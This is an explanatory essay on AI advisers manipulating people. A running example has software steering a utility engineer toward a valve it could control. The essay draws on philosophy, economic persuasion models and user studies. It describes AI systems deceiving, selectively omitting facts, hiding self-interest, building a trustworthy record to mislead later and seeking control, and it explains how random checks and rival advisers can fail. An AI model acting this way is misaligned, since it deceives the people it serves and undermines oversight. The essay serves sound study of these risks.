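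Researchers can also change what a system's influence would achieve and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose the utility tells the system that any new valve will be on a circuit that only control-room staff can operate. The city would get the same protection, but the system would be unable to control the valve. If the system then stops recommending valves, that is evidence that it wanted control. If it keeps recommending them, it may have been trying to protect the city, or it may just have learned that engineers approve of valves. A system could also recognise the test and adjust its recommendations to suit.

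The encyclopedia describes several ways to handle the requirement of intent. One is to drop it, and another is to keep it and conclude that software can't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers allow that software manipulates in a looser sense. Klenk's account suggests a further option, because a system can choose its messages without regard for whether they show people good reasons, and this can be established without finding a hidden plan. Another option is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. Burtell and Woodside defined AI persuasion without intent, which is reasonable for studying effects, since a false account of the pipe misleads the engineer whether or not anything planned it. Intent matters more for predicting what the system will do next, because a system aiming at a result will probably try another way if the first one fails.

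### Four tests

These accounts suggest four practical tests. Each depends on something an engineer or investigator could try to find out, though none defines manipulation.

#### Would the influence survive disclosure?

If an influence works only while it is hidden, explaining it should weaken it. Suppose a colleague tells the engineer that the valve would also let the advisory software stop the water if anyone ever connected the two. The engineer might fit the valve anyway, refuse, or fit it on a circuit that the software can't reach. In the last case, the result of the test is mixed. The engineer still accepts the system's argument for having a valve, but would have installed a different kind had the system's silence about control gone unnoticed.

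In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Some participants used an interface that pointed out and explained the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants without this help. This suggests that much of the influence depended on concealment. But the interface also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative, and every participant talked to a chatbot with a harmful goal, so the experiment can't show how much the same warnings would have weakened honest advice.

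An engineer could likewise reject a good valve because the word "control" alarmed them. Disclosure can also fail to protect people from manipulation. Guilt trips often work even when disclosed, and Smith and colleagues cite earlier findings that people may feel more pressure to follow biased advice once they know about the bias. It is also unclear how much a system must disclose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that people already understand roughly why the warnings are there, and that this is enough unless the real purpose is something else, such as helping the alcohol industry. Engineers have much less experience with advisory software, so it is harder to say what they already understand about it.

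#### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

A year after the engineer fits the valve, the main bursts again and the control room shuts off the water in seconds. The engineer is glad to have the valve and so approves of the result, but the test is about how the system got the engineer to agree. Similarly, the martini drinker was better off sober but could still resent the friends' plan.

Suppose the system had opened every message about the valve by mentioning a flood for which the engineer felt responsible. Looking back, the engineer might reasonably call this cruel or a fair reminder of what was at stake, and may change their mind from one day to the next. The test gives clearer answers when people reject the method whatever the result, as most engineers would if they learned that the system had invented a burst.

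#### Does it work equally well for false conclusions?

Good reasons should be more convincing when the conclusion is true. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", which can move people toward false conclusions as well as true ones. With enough recommendations, an investigator could measure the difference between how often engineers approve right ones and how often they approve wrong ones. In the earlier invented figures, more convincing wording for the system's mistakes cut this difference from 50 percentage points to 30, so the engineers' agreement depended less on whether the system was right.

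The argument for the valve does fairly well on this test. The engineer can check the repair log to see whether the main has burst before, but can't easily check the forecast that it will burst again. If the system has been right about leaks for two years, the engineer might fit any valve it recommended, even a useless one. A trusted doctor has the same power over patients, so failing this test can be a sign of well-earned trust.

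A system can also pass the test and still be manipulating someone. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a person who plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving only sensible advice and sound arguments. The person then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks this was manipulation all along, even though every piece of advice was good and the listener had good reasons to believe it. Testing the individual recommendations would not reveal the plan.

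#### Whose interest does it serve?

Advice is usually meant to benefit the person who receives it, but an engineer at work is supposed to serve the utility and the city, so advice to the engineer should serve their interests too. The valve probably does. It may also benefit a company that sells valves, or an AI system whose goal would be easier to reach with more equipment under its control.

It is therefore more useful to ask what the adviser would have recommended if it had nothing to gain than to ask who benefits. An ordinary manual valve in a better place, or a valve that closes by itself when the pressure drops, might protect the city just as well. If the system never mentions such options, its advice looks more self-interested. Even then the answer may be unclear, because the alternatives are rarely equally good and a small difference in cost could explain the choice. The test also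 misses some manipulation. The friends who posted the articles about alcohol were acting in the drinker's interest, but Susser and colleagues still count what they did as manipulation.

### Four hard cases

#### True but selected facts

Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep a friend from boarding a plane by talking about recent crashes, all of them real. The system at the utility could do the same by reporting both bursts without mentioning that a crew has since replaced the pipe. But every adviser has to leave things out, and an engineer who asked for a recommendation doesn't want every sensor reading.

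The same fact can also lead to different decisions depending on its wording. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor who doesn't want to give a very old patient an expensive treatment tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. Both figures are accurate. Some defenders of such framing argue that it can't be manipulative, because the doctor has to choose some wording. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

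Whether an omission is fair depends on the adviser's reason for it. An adviser can fairly leave out a fact they think wouldn't matter to the engineer, but it is unfair to leave one out because it would. Not mentioning the replaced pipe was clearly unfair. Many omissions are harder to classify, and an adviser who knows much more than the listener can strongly influence the listener using only accurate facts.

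#### Reasons that no human can follow

Suppose the system predicts that the main will fail within a year, based on a pattern in millions of pressure readings that no engineer could work through. It could cite the two bursts instead, because people understand bursts. Each statement would be true, but the engineer would misunderstand why the system recommended the valve, and could waste time debating a reason that played no part in the recommendation.

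The system would be more honest if it told the engineer that it can't give a checkable reason and offered its record of past predictions. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion leaves room for this, since a good record may count as trustworthy evidence. But the engineer would then be judging the adviser instead of the argument, so this isn't advice in the strict sense. It is closer to taking a medicine because the doctor has been right before. Relying on the record is fine if it is good and covers decisions of the same kind, but a record of finding leaks wouldn't help the engineer much in deciding whether the system should have a way to shut off the water.

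#### Help that also benefits the adviser

A dentist who recommends a filling earns money from it, but people don't call that manipulation if the tooth is decayed. The patient knows that dentists charge for fillings and can allow for it. Gorin describes a politician whose motive is hidden. She cares only about global warming, but she campaigns on popular policies, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were all the right ones.

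His verdict is plausible because many of those voters would have chosen someone else if they had known about the hidden aim. By the same standard, a valve recommendation that serves both the city and the system is advice if the engineer knows about the benefit to the system, or wouldn't care about it. It becomes doubtful as advice when the system conceals that benefit because the engineer would object, even if every point in favour of the valve is correct.

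#### Influence that changes the person's values

The test of reflection assumes that the person's values stay the same. Bob, the man whose AI system turned him into a believer in conspiracy theories, would have objected to the change beforehand and approved of it afterwards. Something similar could happen at the utility if, for two years, the system praised fast shutdowns in its weekly reports and described each delay in detail. The engineers could slowly come to care more about speed and less about having a person decide when to close a valve, until they welcomed software control of the main, which they would once have refused.

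Judging a system's influence by people's old values would rule out a lot of education, since apprentices also learn to care about things that once bored them, but judging it by their new values would reward the system for changing those values. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they would like to change and, later, whether they approve of the change, which helps when the two answers agree. They also discuss comparing people with how they would have changed without the system, but that baseline is hard to define. For a social media feed, it could be random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's feed or no feed, and each would have changed people differently.

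When a person's answer before a change in priorities conflicts with their answer after it, the other tests can still apply to the change itself. The engineers can ask whether the system told them it was trying to change their priorities, and whether the reports would have been just as convincing if remote shutdowns had turned out to be more dangerous. These tests stop working if the system has also taught the engineers not to care about secrecy or accuracy, because then the answers would no longer bother them.

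### Is there a sharp line?

Susser and colleagues think there is a sharp line between advice and manipulation, at least in principle. Only people who know about an influence can argue with it, discount it or brace themselves against it, so open and hidden influence seem to differ in kind. Klenk draws the line elsewhere but agrees that an action is either manipulative or not, and that only its wrongness comes in degrees.

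The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, describes a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, that an influence can have to varying degrees. He counts many harmless things as manipulation, including some of the ways people put a nervous companion at ease. AI researchers face the same problem. El-Sayed and colleagues call their own distinction "hard to sustain in practice" because many conversations mix both kinds of influence. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

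The case against a sharp line is stronger, because even hiddenness comes in degrees. An engineer may know that a company sells the advisory software, suspect that it has other products, and not know that it makes valves. There are still clear cases on both sides. Inventing a third burst to get the valve fitted is manipulation under the trickery account, the hidden-influence account and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. None of the three would count it as manipulation to give the engineer the full repair history, the alternatives and a note of who gains from each.

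Other philosophers think the definition matters less than people suppose. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law if it picks out the forms worth regulating. The European Union's ban, for example, applies only to practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Such a threshold makes a rule easier to apply, but Akbulut and colleagues warn that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. A system that slightly misled every engineer in a country about valves might never cross the threshold in any one case.

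## Can people tell when an adviser who knows more is steering them?

To judge whether a recommendation is honest, an engineer has to find out what the adviser left out and what it stands to gain. Both are hard to discover when the adviser knows far more about the pipes. Economists studied this problem long before chatbots existed, but their models assume a listener who knows that the adviser has its own interests and who reasons perfectly about them. Real engineers usually know less about the adviser's interests and reason less carefully.

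### What a biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the listener doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision. The adviser sends a message, and then the listener decides. In the simplest version, sending a message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff, the listener can't check whether it is true, and both sides know how far apart their interests are. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

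Suppose a water main needs between $0 and $1 million of work, with every amount equally likely. The advisory system has the exact figure. The engineer's target is to spend exactly that much, while the system's target is $100,000 higher, perhaps because its maker sells the parts. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual spending and its target. The $100,000 gap is the system's bias, which is 0.1 on a scale where $1 million is 1.

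The engineer can't trust an exact figure from the system. If the engineer believed whatever the system reported, the system would add $100,000 to the true amount. If the engineer expected this and subtracted $100,000, the system would add $200,000, and so on without end.

A vague message can be credible, however. Suppose the system says only whether the job is small (under $300,000) or big. The engineer then spends the average for that range, which is $150,000 for a small job and $650,000 for a big one. If the main needs exactly $300,000 of work, the system's preferred spending is $400,000. Both amounts are $250,000 away from that, so either message suits it equally well. If the main needs less, the system does better by saying "small", and if it needs more, by saying "big", so telling the truth is in its own interest.

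The dividing line must be at 0.3. If it were halfway, the engineer would spend $250,000 on a job the system called small and $750,000 on one it called big. A system that knew the main needed $450,000 of work would want to spend $550,000, which is closer to $750,000, so it would call a small job big. For the messages to be credible, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit. Three ranges don't, because even if the lowest had zero length, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8, a total of 1.2 on a scale of length 1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, because the upper would have to be longer than the lower by at least the entire scale. Nothing the system says is then credible, and the engineer does best to ignore it and spend $500,000.

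Crawford and Sobel proved that an adviser's credible messages always amount to reporting only a range. They also showed, under some further assumptions, that the listener does better as the two sides' interests become more similar.

Because the two credible messages are vague, they only reduce the engineer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about $289,000 with no advice to about $176,000. An engineer who naively spent whatever the system recommended would be off by only $100,000. When the bias is small, then, being suspicious of an adviser can lead to larger errors than accepting the biased advice.

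Both the naive and the suspicious approach are dangerous when the engineer has misjudged the bias. Suppose the engineer thinks the bias is 0.1 but it is really 0.4. The system will then call every job big, and the engineer will spend $650,000 even on mains that need almost nothing. In the model, the engineer's protection depends on knowing the adviser's interests, which an engineer dealing with a new AI system is unlikely to know.

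### Steering someone with a truthful test

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied an adviser who reports every result truthfully. The adviser influences the listener only by choosing what to investigate.

Suppose any given main has a 30% chance of needing a remote valve. The engineer should fit one only if the chance is at least 50%, because an unnecessary valve wastes as much as a necessary one saves. The system's objective is to get as many valves fitted as possible. The engineer fits none if the system runs no test, and fits them on the 30% of mains that need them if it runs a perfect test.

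The system can get more valves fitted by using a less accurate test. Out of 100 mains, it could choose a pressure test so sensitive that the alarm goes off for all 30 that need a valve and for 30 of the 70 that don't. When the alarm goes off, the chance that the main needs a valve is then 30 in 60, or 50%, which is just enough for the engineer to act. The engineer fits 60 valves, twice as many as after a perfect test. With any more false alarms, the chance would fall below 50% and the engineer would ignore the alarm, so the system can't get valves fitted on more than 60% of the mains.

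The engineer knows the starting chance, the system's preference for valves, how the test works, its false alarm rate and the true result. All of the engineer's beliefs are correct. But the advice is worth nothing to the utility, because the 30 unnecessary valves waste as much as the 30 necessary ones save. Disclosure would change little, since the only thing left to disclose is that the system could have run a better test.

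An engineer who sees this can choose the test or set a stricter rule in advance. If the utility announces that it will fit valves only where the chance that a main needs one is at least 75%, the system's best test sets off the alarm for 40 mains, 30 of which need a valve. The utility now gains from the advice, even though its rule excludes some valves that would be barely worth fitting.

The model also assumes that the adviser must report whatever the test finds. A system that could test in private might run five tests and mention only one. The *2026 Annual Conference Report* of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research in which a language model advised business decision-makers. When the researchers told it to "maximize profits", it suppressed signs of risk and filtered out inconvenient information.

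Listeners can sometimes work out what an adviser has hidden. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. If the engineer knows that the system has the repair log, withholding it suggests that the log doesn't support the system's case, because the system would have shown one that did. The system therefore has a reason to show all but the worst logs. This reasoning fails if the engineer doesn't know that the evidence exists. An engineer can ask whether anyone has replaced the pipe, but is unlikely to ask about one pattern among millions of pressure readings.

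### What a thousand good recommendations prove

Engineers rarely calculate any of this and mostly go by whether the adviser has been right before. Suppose the system has made a thousand recommendations, all of them good. If the engineer began with no idea how reliable it was, and the next decision is of the same kind, then by a standard rule of probability the chance that the next recommendation is also good is 1,001 in 1,002.

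A record of a thousand good recommendations is strong evidence against a system that misleads people at random. A system that gave bad advice 1% of the time would have about one chance in 23,000 of producing that record. But a system that gives good advice until a decision matters enough to its goals will have the same record as an honest one. If an engineer initially thought there was a 5% chance that the system was of this kind and a 95% chance that it was honest, the thousand good recommendations should not change those estimates.

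But the record has removed the doubts about competence that used to make the engineer check, so a bad recommendation that would have failed in the first week may now succeed. Gorin's liar relies on the same effect, giving sound advice for two months to prepare for one enormous lie.

An AI system could have this kind of record without planning anything. It may be good at the routine decisions it was trained on and bad at a rare one that looks similar. Its developers may also have updated it last week, in which case part of the record comes from a different system.

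#### When reputation is enough

An adviser that benefits from keeping its listener's trust has a reason to be honest. Suppose each future recommendation is worth 1 to the system, it would make 50 more if the engineer kept trusting it, and a bad one has a 40% chance of being discovered and ending that trust. By giving bad advice, the system loses an average of 20 in future value, so it benefits only if the advice gains it more than that.

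An adviser's concern for its reputation therefore protects people better in ordinary decisions than in exceptional ones. This protection fails when nobody would find out that the advice was bad, or when the adviser expects to be replaced soon. It also fails when the adviser would no longer need people's trust if it succeeded, as might happen if the valve gave the system control of the water.

#### When checking is enough

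If the engineer thoroughly checks one recommendation in ten, chosen at random, a system that gives 20 bad recommendations has a 12% chance of getting them all through, while a system that gives one has a 90% chance. Random checks work well against repeated bad recommendations, but a rare decision that would be hard to reverse needs its own check. That check helps only if the engineer can get the facts without relying on the adviser.

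To check an AI adviser, a user can ask it the same question several times while pretending to be different people, which is difficult to do with a human adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that tilts its answers, and shows that users can work out how far its advice responds to the facts by varying the preferences and beliefs they state. An engineer could ask about the valve once as an enthusiast and once as a sceptic. This would expose an adviser that tells people what they want to hear, but a system whose own goals favoured the valve might recommend it both times. In the same model, the least informed people, who most need help, get the most tilted advice.

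#### When a rival adviser is enough

A second adviser is most useful if its interests oppose the first's and both can prove what they say. Software from a company that makes manual valves would readily point out that a crew had already replaced the pipe. Two copies of the same model are much less useful, since they probably share the same leanings and blind spots. If two systems give conflicting forecasts that the engineer can't check, the engineer may choose the better-written one. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other face the same difficulty.

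### Do people notice?

In the models, the listener knows the adviser's interests, but experimenters can hide those interests and see who becomes suspicious. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all based on GPT-4o. One was meant to help. The researchers gave another a hidden objective, with 100 points for steering the person to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics. All three had information about the person's personality traits.

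Each participant considered either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. They rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an adviser. Participants who talked to the steering advisers switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. Those who talked to the helpful adviser did so in 12.8% of the emotional cases. For the financial cases, the preprint gives 28.3% in its results but 35.8% in its abstract. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the version published in the journal PNAS in September 2026 reports shifts towards the worse option of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

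The table gives the percentage of participants who called their adviser helpful, and the percentage who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

| Adviser | Financial: helpful | Financial: suspicious | Emotional: helpful | Emotional: suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to help | 97.5 | 0 | 87.1 | 2.5 |
| Hidden objective | 86.8 | 13.2 | 86.4 | 8.1 |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9 | 28.9 | 75.6 | 9.7 |

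The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, so the true level of suspicion was probably higher. Even so, most people seem to have noticed nothing. The tactics did not reliably increase the adviser's influence, but in the financial scenarios they appear to have made that influence easier to spot, so a system would be more likely to go unnoticed without them. The products were fictional, with no brand names and no money at stake, so participants had little to check and little reason to try.

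#### When the misleading model is better liked

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. Nearly all the theories were false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two changes could be due to chance.

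People judged the misleading model to be about as unbiased as the model that argued against the theory, although 26.5% of the misleading model's checkable claims were false, compared with 11.8% of the other's. They also liked the misleading model slightly better. They rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the other model's, and their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to it, compared with 0.37 after talking to the other.

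The difference in trust is small, and it may have little to do with deception. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading model's answers supported their views while the other model's contradicted them. The result is therefore weak evidence that people are gullible in general, but an engineer who already likes the idea of a valve could be misled in the same way.

Costello and colleagues then told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. False claims by the model arguing for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The instruction hardly affected the model arguing against the theories. Part of the drop in persuasive effect came from conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, and sometimes argued against it as it laid out the facts. But when it argued for the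 theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect using mostly true statements. Checking each claim would not have protected people from those arguments, because the problem was how the model selected and arranged the facts.

Corrections worked well after the first experiment. The researchers told the participants they had been misled, and had the false claims rebutted in a second conversation. Belief then fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. People can evidently change their minds back, but these participants had help from researchers who already knew which claims were false.

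### Are experts harder to steer?

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians from 42 countries on anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. Doctors advised on cases in their own field should be much harder to fool than people choosing an imaginary fitness tracker. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. The model steered them towards the correct options under one set, and towards options that an expert panel had agreed were harmful under the other.

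The physicians made the harmful choice in 2% of targeted decisions with the honest version and 49% with the steering version. Correct choices fell from 83% to 25%. The researchers found no clear sign that experience protected the physicians. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the steering version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the study said they suspected systematic steering.

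This is the most worrying result of its kind, because the decisions had agreed answers and the participants were qualified to find them. Physicians on a real ward can also examine the patient and talk to colleagues, and they might be slower to accept strange advice when someone could die. Still, an engineer's expertise may protect less than it seems to, particularly if the engineer knows about the pipes only from the system's messages.

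#### Judgment calls with no right answer

Many expert decisions have more than one defensible answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what causes what from data) to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Their study, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, came from the AI company Anthropic, and the specialists worked with its AI programming agent, Claude Code. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

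For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the AI agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case it could. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the researchers told the agent to switch options if the data clearly favoured the other one. The participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. (Some news coverage misreported this as 86% of participants.) Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent argued for the other one.

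The AI agent had less success when it argued directly for a final recommendation. Its preference shifted that decision by 17 points, which could have been chance. But predictions based only on the coin flips for the earlier choices were right for 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but it suggests a plausible way to steer an expert. Engineers who would argue about whether to fit a valve may accept, with little thought, a definition of leak risk that makes the valve look necessary.

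When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the AI agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These figures are weaker evidence of unconscious influence than they appear. People normally justify a choice without saying where they heard their reasons, and someone convinced by a good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own. The participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along.

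Following the AI agent was also reasonable, since both options were defensible and a participant with no strong view lost nothing by accepting its suggestion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. The danger comes from many experts using the same model, because a hundred analysts who each accept the method it suggests will appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

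### Automation bias

People can follow an adviser into error even if nobody designed it to mislead them. Automation bias is the habit of deferring to a machine even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This habit makes bad advice harder to detect, because people who rarely question advice will rarely discover that it was bad.

Skill doesn't always protect people from being steered. An essay in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers were worse at finding the difficult cancers when they used the software. In another experiment the essay describes, researchers altered the asking prices of houses. The prices swayed estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it, while most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on the property's features.

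In experiments by the University of Pennsylvania researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, 359 people answered questions and could ask ChatGPT for help. AI Productivity's *UPenn Study* reports that participants followed ChatGPT's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they followed bad advice only about 13 percentage points less often.

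Current AI agents do whole pieces of work, which gives people more to check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, and finished less as a result. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but it shows why employers might not get careful checking even from capable staff. If the utility measures how many jobs its engineers close each week, those who check carefully will look slow.

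People can also trust a machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that read X-rays better than two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overruled its confident predictions. General advice to be more sceptical would make this problem worse. The radiologists needed to know when the tool was likely to be right.

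People can trust an adviser without following its recommendations. In Cheung's *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, so they had noticed the flattery. Yet donations were about the same in all three groups. People may have firmer views about donating than about an unfamiliar medical or statistical problem.

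### Why suspicion is hard to keep up

Constant suspicion is impractical if most advice is honest. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found signs in about 1 in 1,300 that the chatbot had distorted the user's view of reality. Such distortion isn't the same as deliberate steering, but suppose steering were equally common. A very alert user who noticed 80% of it, and wrongly suspected only 5% of honest conversations, would be right about roughly one suspicion in 80, and most people would stop being suspicious long before they caught a real case.

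A general warning may not help much. In experiments with more than 2,500 people, researchers had a writing tool suggest words that favoured one side of an issue such as the death penalty. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions shifted the writers' own attitudes, often without their noticing. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not prevent the shift.

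Explanations did work in studies by Smith and colleagues, whose interface pointed out a chatbot's tactics as it used them, and by Costello and colleagues, who rebutted particular false claims, possibly because they gave people something specific to reject. Someone who has written an essay with biased suggestions now feels that the opinions in it are their own, and has no specific false claim to take back. Similarly, an engineer who hears that the advisory software "may be biased" has nothing specific to check, but one who hears that a crew replaced the pipe last year can go and look at it.

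## How well can today's AI systems get people to act?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions, which participants rate before and after they talk to a chatbot. But people don't always act on what they agree with. An engineer can agree that a water main needs a remote valve and still never fit one. Fewer experiments measure whether participants then do something, and the best of these suggest that changing people's minds and getting them to act work in different ways and on different people.

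### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers assigned each participant a real petition from a campaigning organisation, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system or the treatment of mother pigs. Participants then exchanged text messages for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had told the model to get the person to sign without revealing that this was its aim. A control group instead talked to a model about something neutral, such as recycling.

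Afterwards everyone had the chance to sign. Those who said they wanted to could open the petition, where they had to enter their first and last names and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. This is a much better measure than asking people whether they would sign, since many people say yes to a good cause and then do nothing.

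In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely. The researchers also changed the instructions to the models and some of the petitions between the experiments, so the rise doesn't measure progress in AI. They reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the model's effects were about as large as those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messaging, and often larger, though the earlier studies varied a lot.

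The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, each participant received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive model gave 8p more on average, or about 5% of the bonus. When participants could later move the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, this group was 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the original organisation. In the second experiment, the model made people 6.1 points more likely to choose the organisation when they had 25p to allocate.

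One of the tests resembled work. Participants could raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The persuaded group made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. Much of that difference came from a single petition, about child poverty, and without it the difference could have been chance. This result is much less impressive than the result for signatures. Although clicking is only one artificial task, it is more relevant to a system that needs someone to spend an afternoon fitting a valve, because filling in a form for a minute is a poor guide to whether people will keep going at something dull.

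### Agreement and action

The conversations also slightly changed what people thought of the petitions. In the second experiment, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings are spread). But action did not simply follow from agreement, since the versions of the conversation that changed the most minds did not also produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

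These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they are based on only eight strategies. With that few, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible, by a standard approximation, with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8, so a fairly strong link between agreement and action could have gone undetected.

The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling a model to supply facts and evidence about the issue had nearly three times as much effect on people's support for the petition as other instructions, but it produced no more signatures. In the second, the same instruction was among the best of the eight at changing minds but the worst at getting people to sign. How much participants said they had learned from each version closely matched how far it changed their attitudes, but had no clear relationship with how many of them signed.

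The other strategies included appealing to people's emotions, helping them plan when and how they would act, and getting them to agree to small things first. One strategy let the model use any of the others. All eight increased signing, from 16.2 points for the least effective to 23.7 for the combined strategy, so the choice of strategy made fairly little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to influencing people's actions this way is probably getting them into the conversation at all. Another possibility is that people sign when someone spends seven minutes on a cause with them and then presents the form, largely regardless of what that person says. The experiments had no group that received only a short, polite request, so they can't show how much persuasion added to the effect of simply asking.

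The two effects also came from different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who already cares about mother pigs needs little convincing and may never have signed anything because nobody had asked.

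The result is weak evidence that a conversation can make people act against their convictions, because most of those who acted were doing something they already approved of. But an AI system may not have to change anyone's mind if it can reach someone who already favors the task. For example, a system that needs a remote-controlled valve fitted at a utility with forty engineers could write to all of them. It would need only one who already wanted remote valves, and wouldn't have to win over those who distrust them.

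### AI against expert persuaders

The petition experiments compared AI with no persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuading, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

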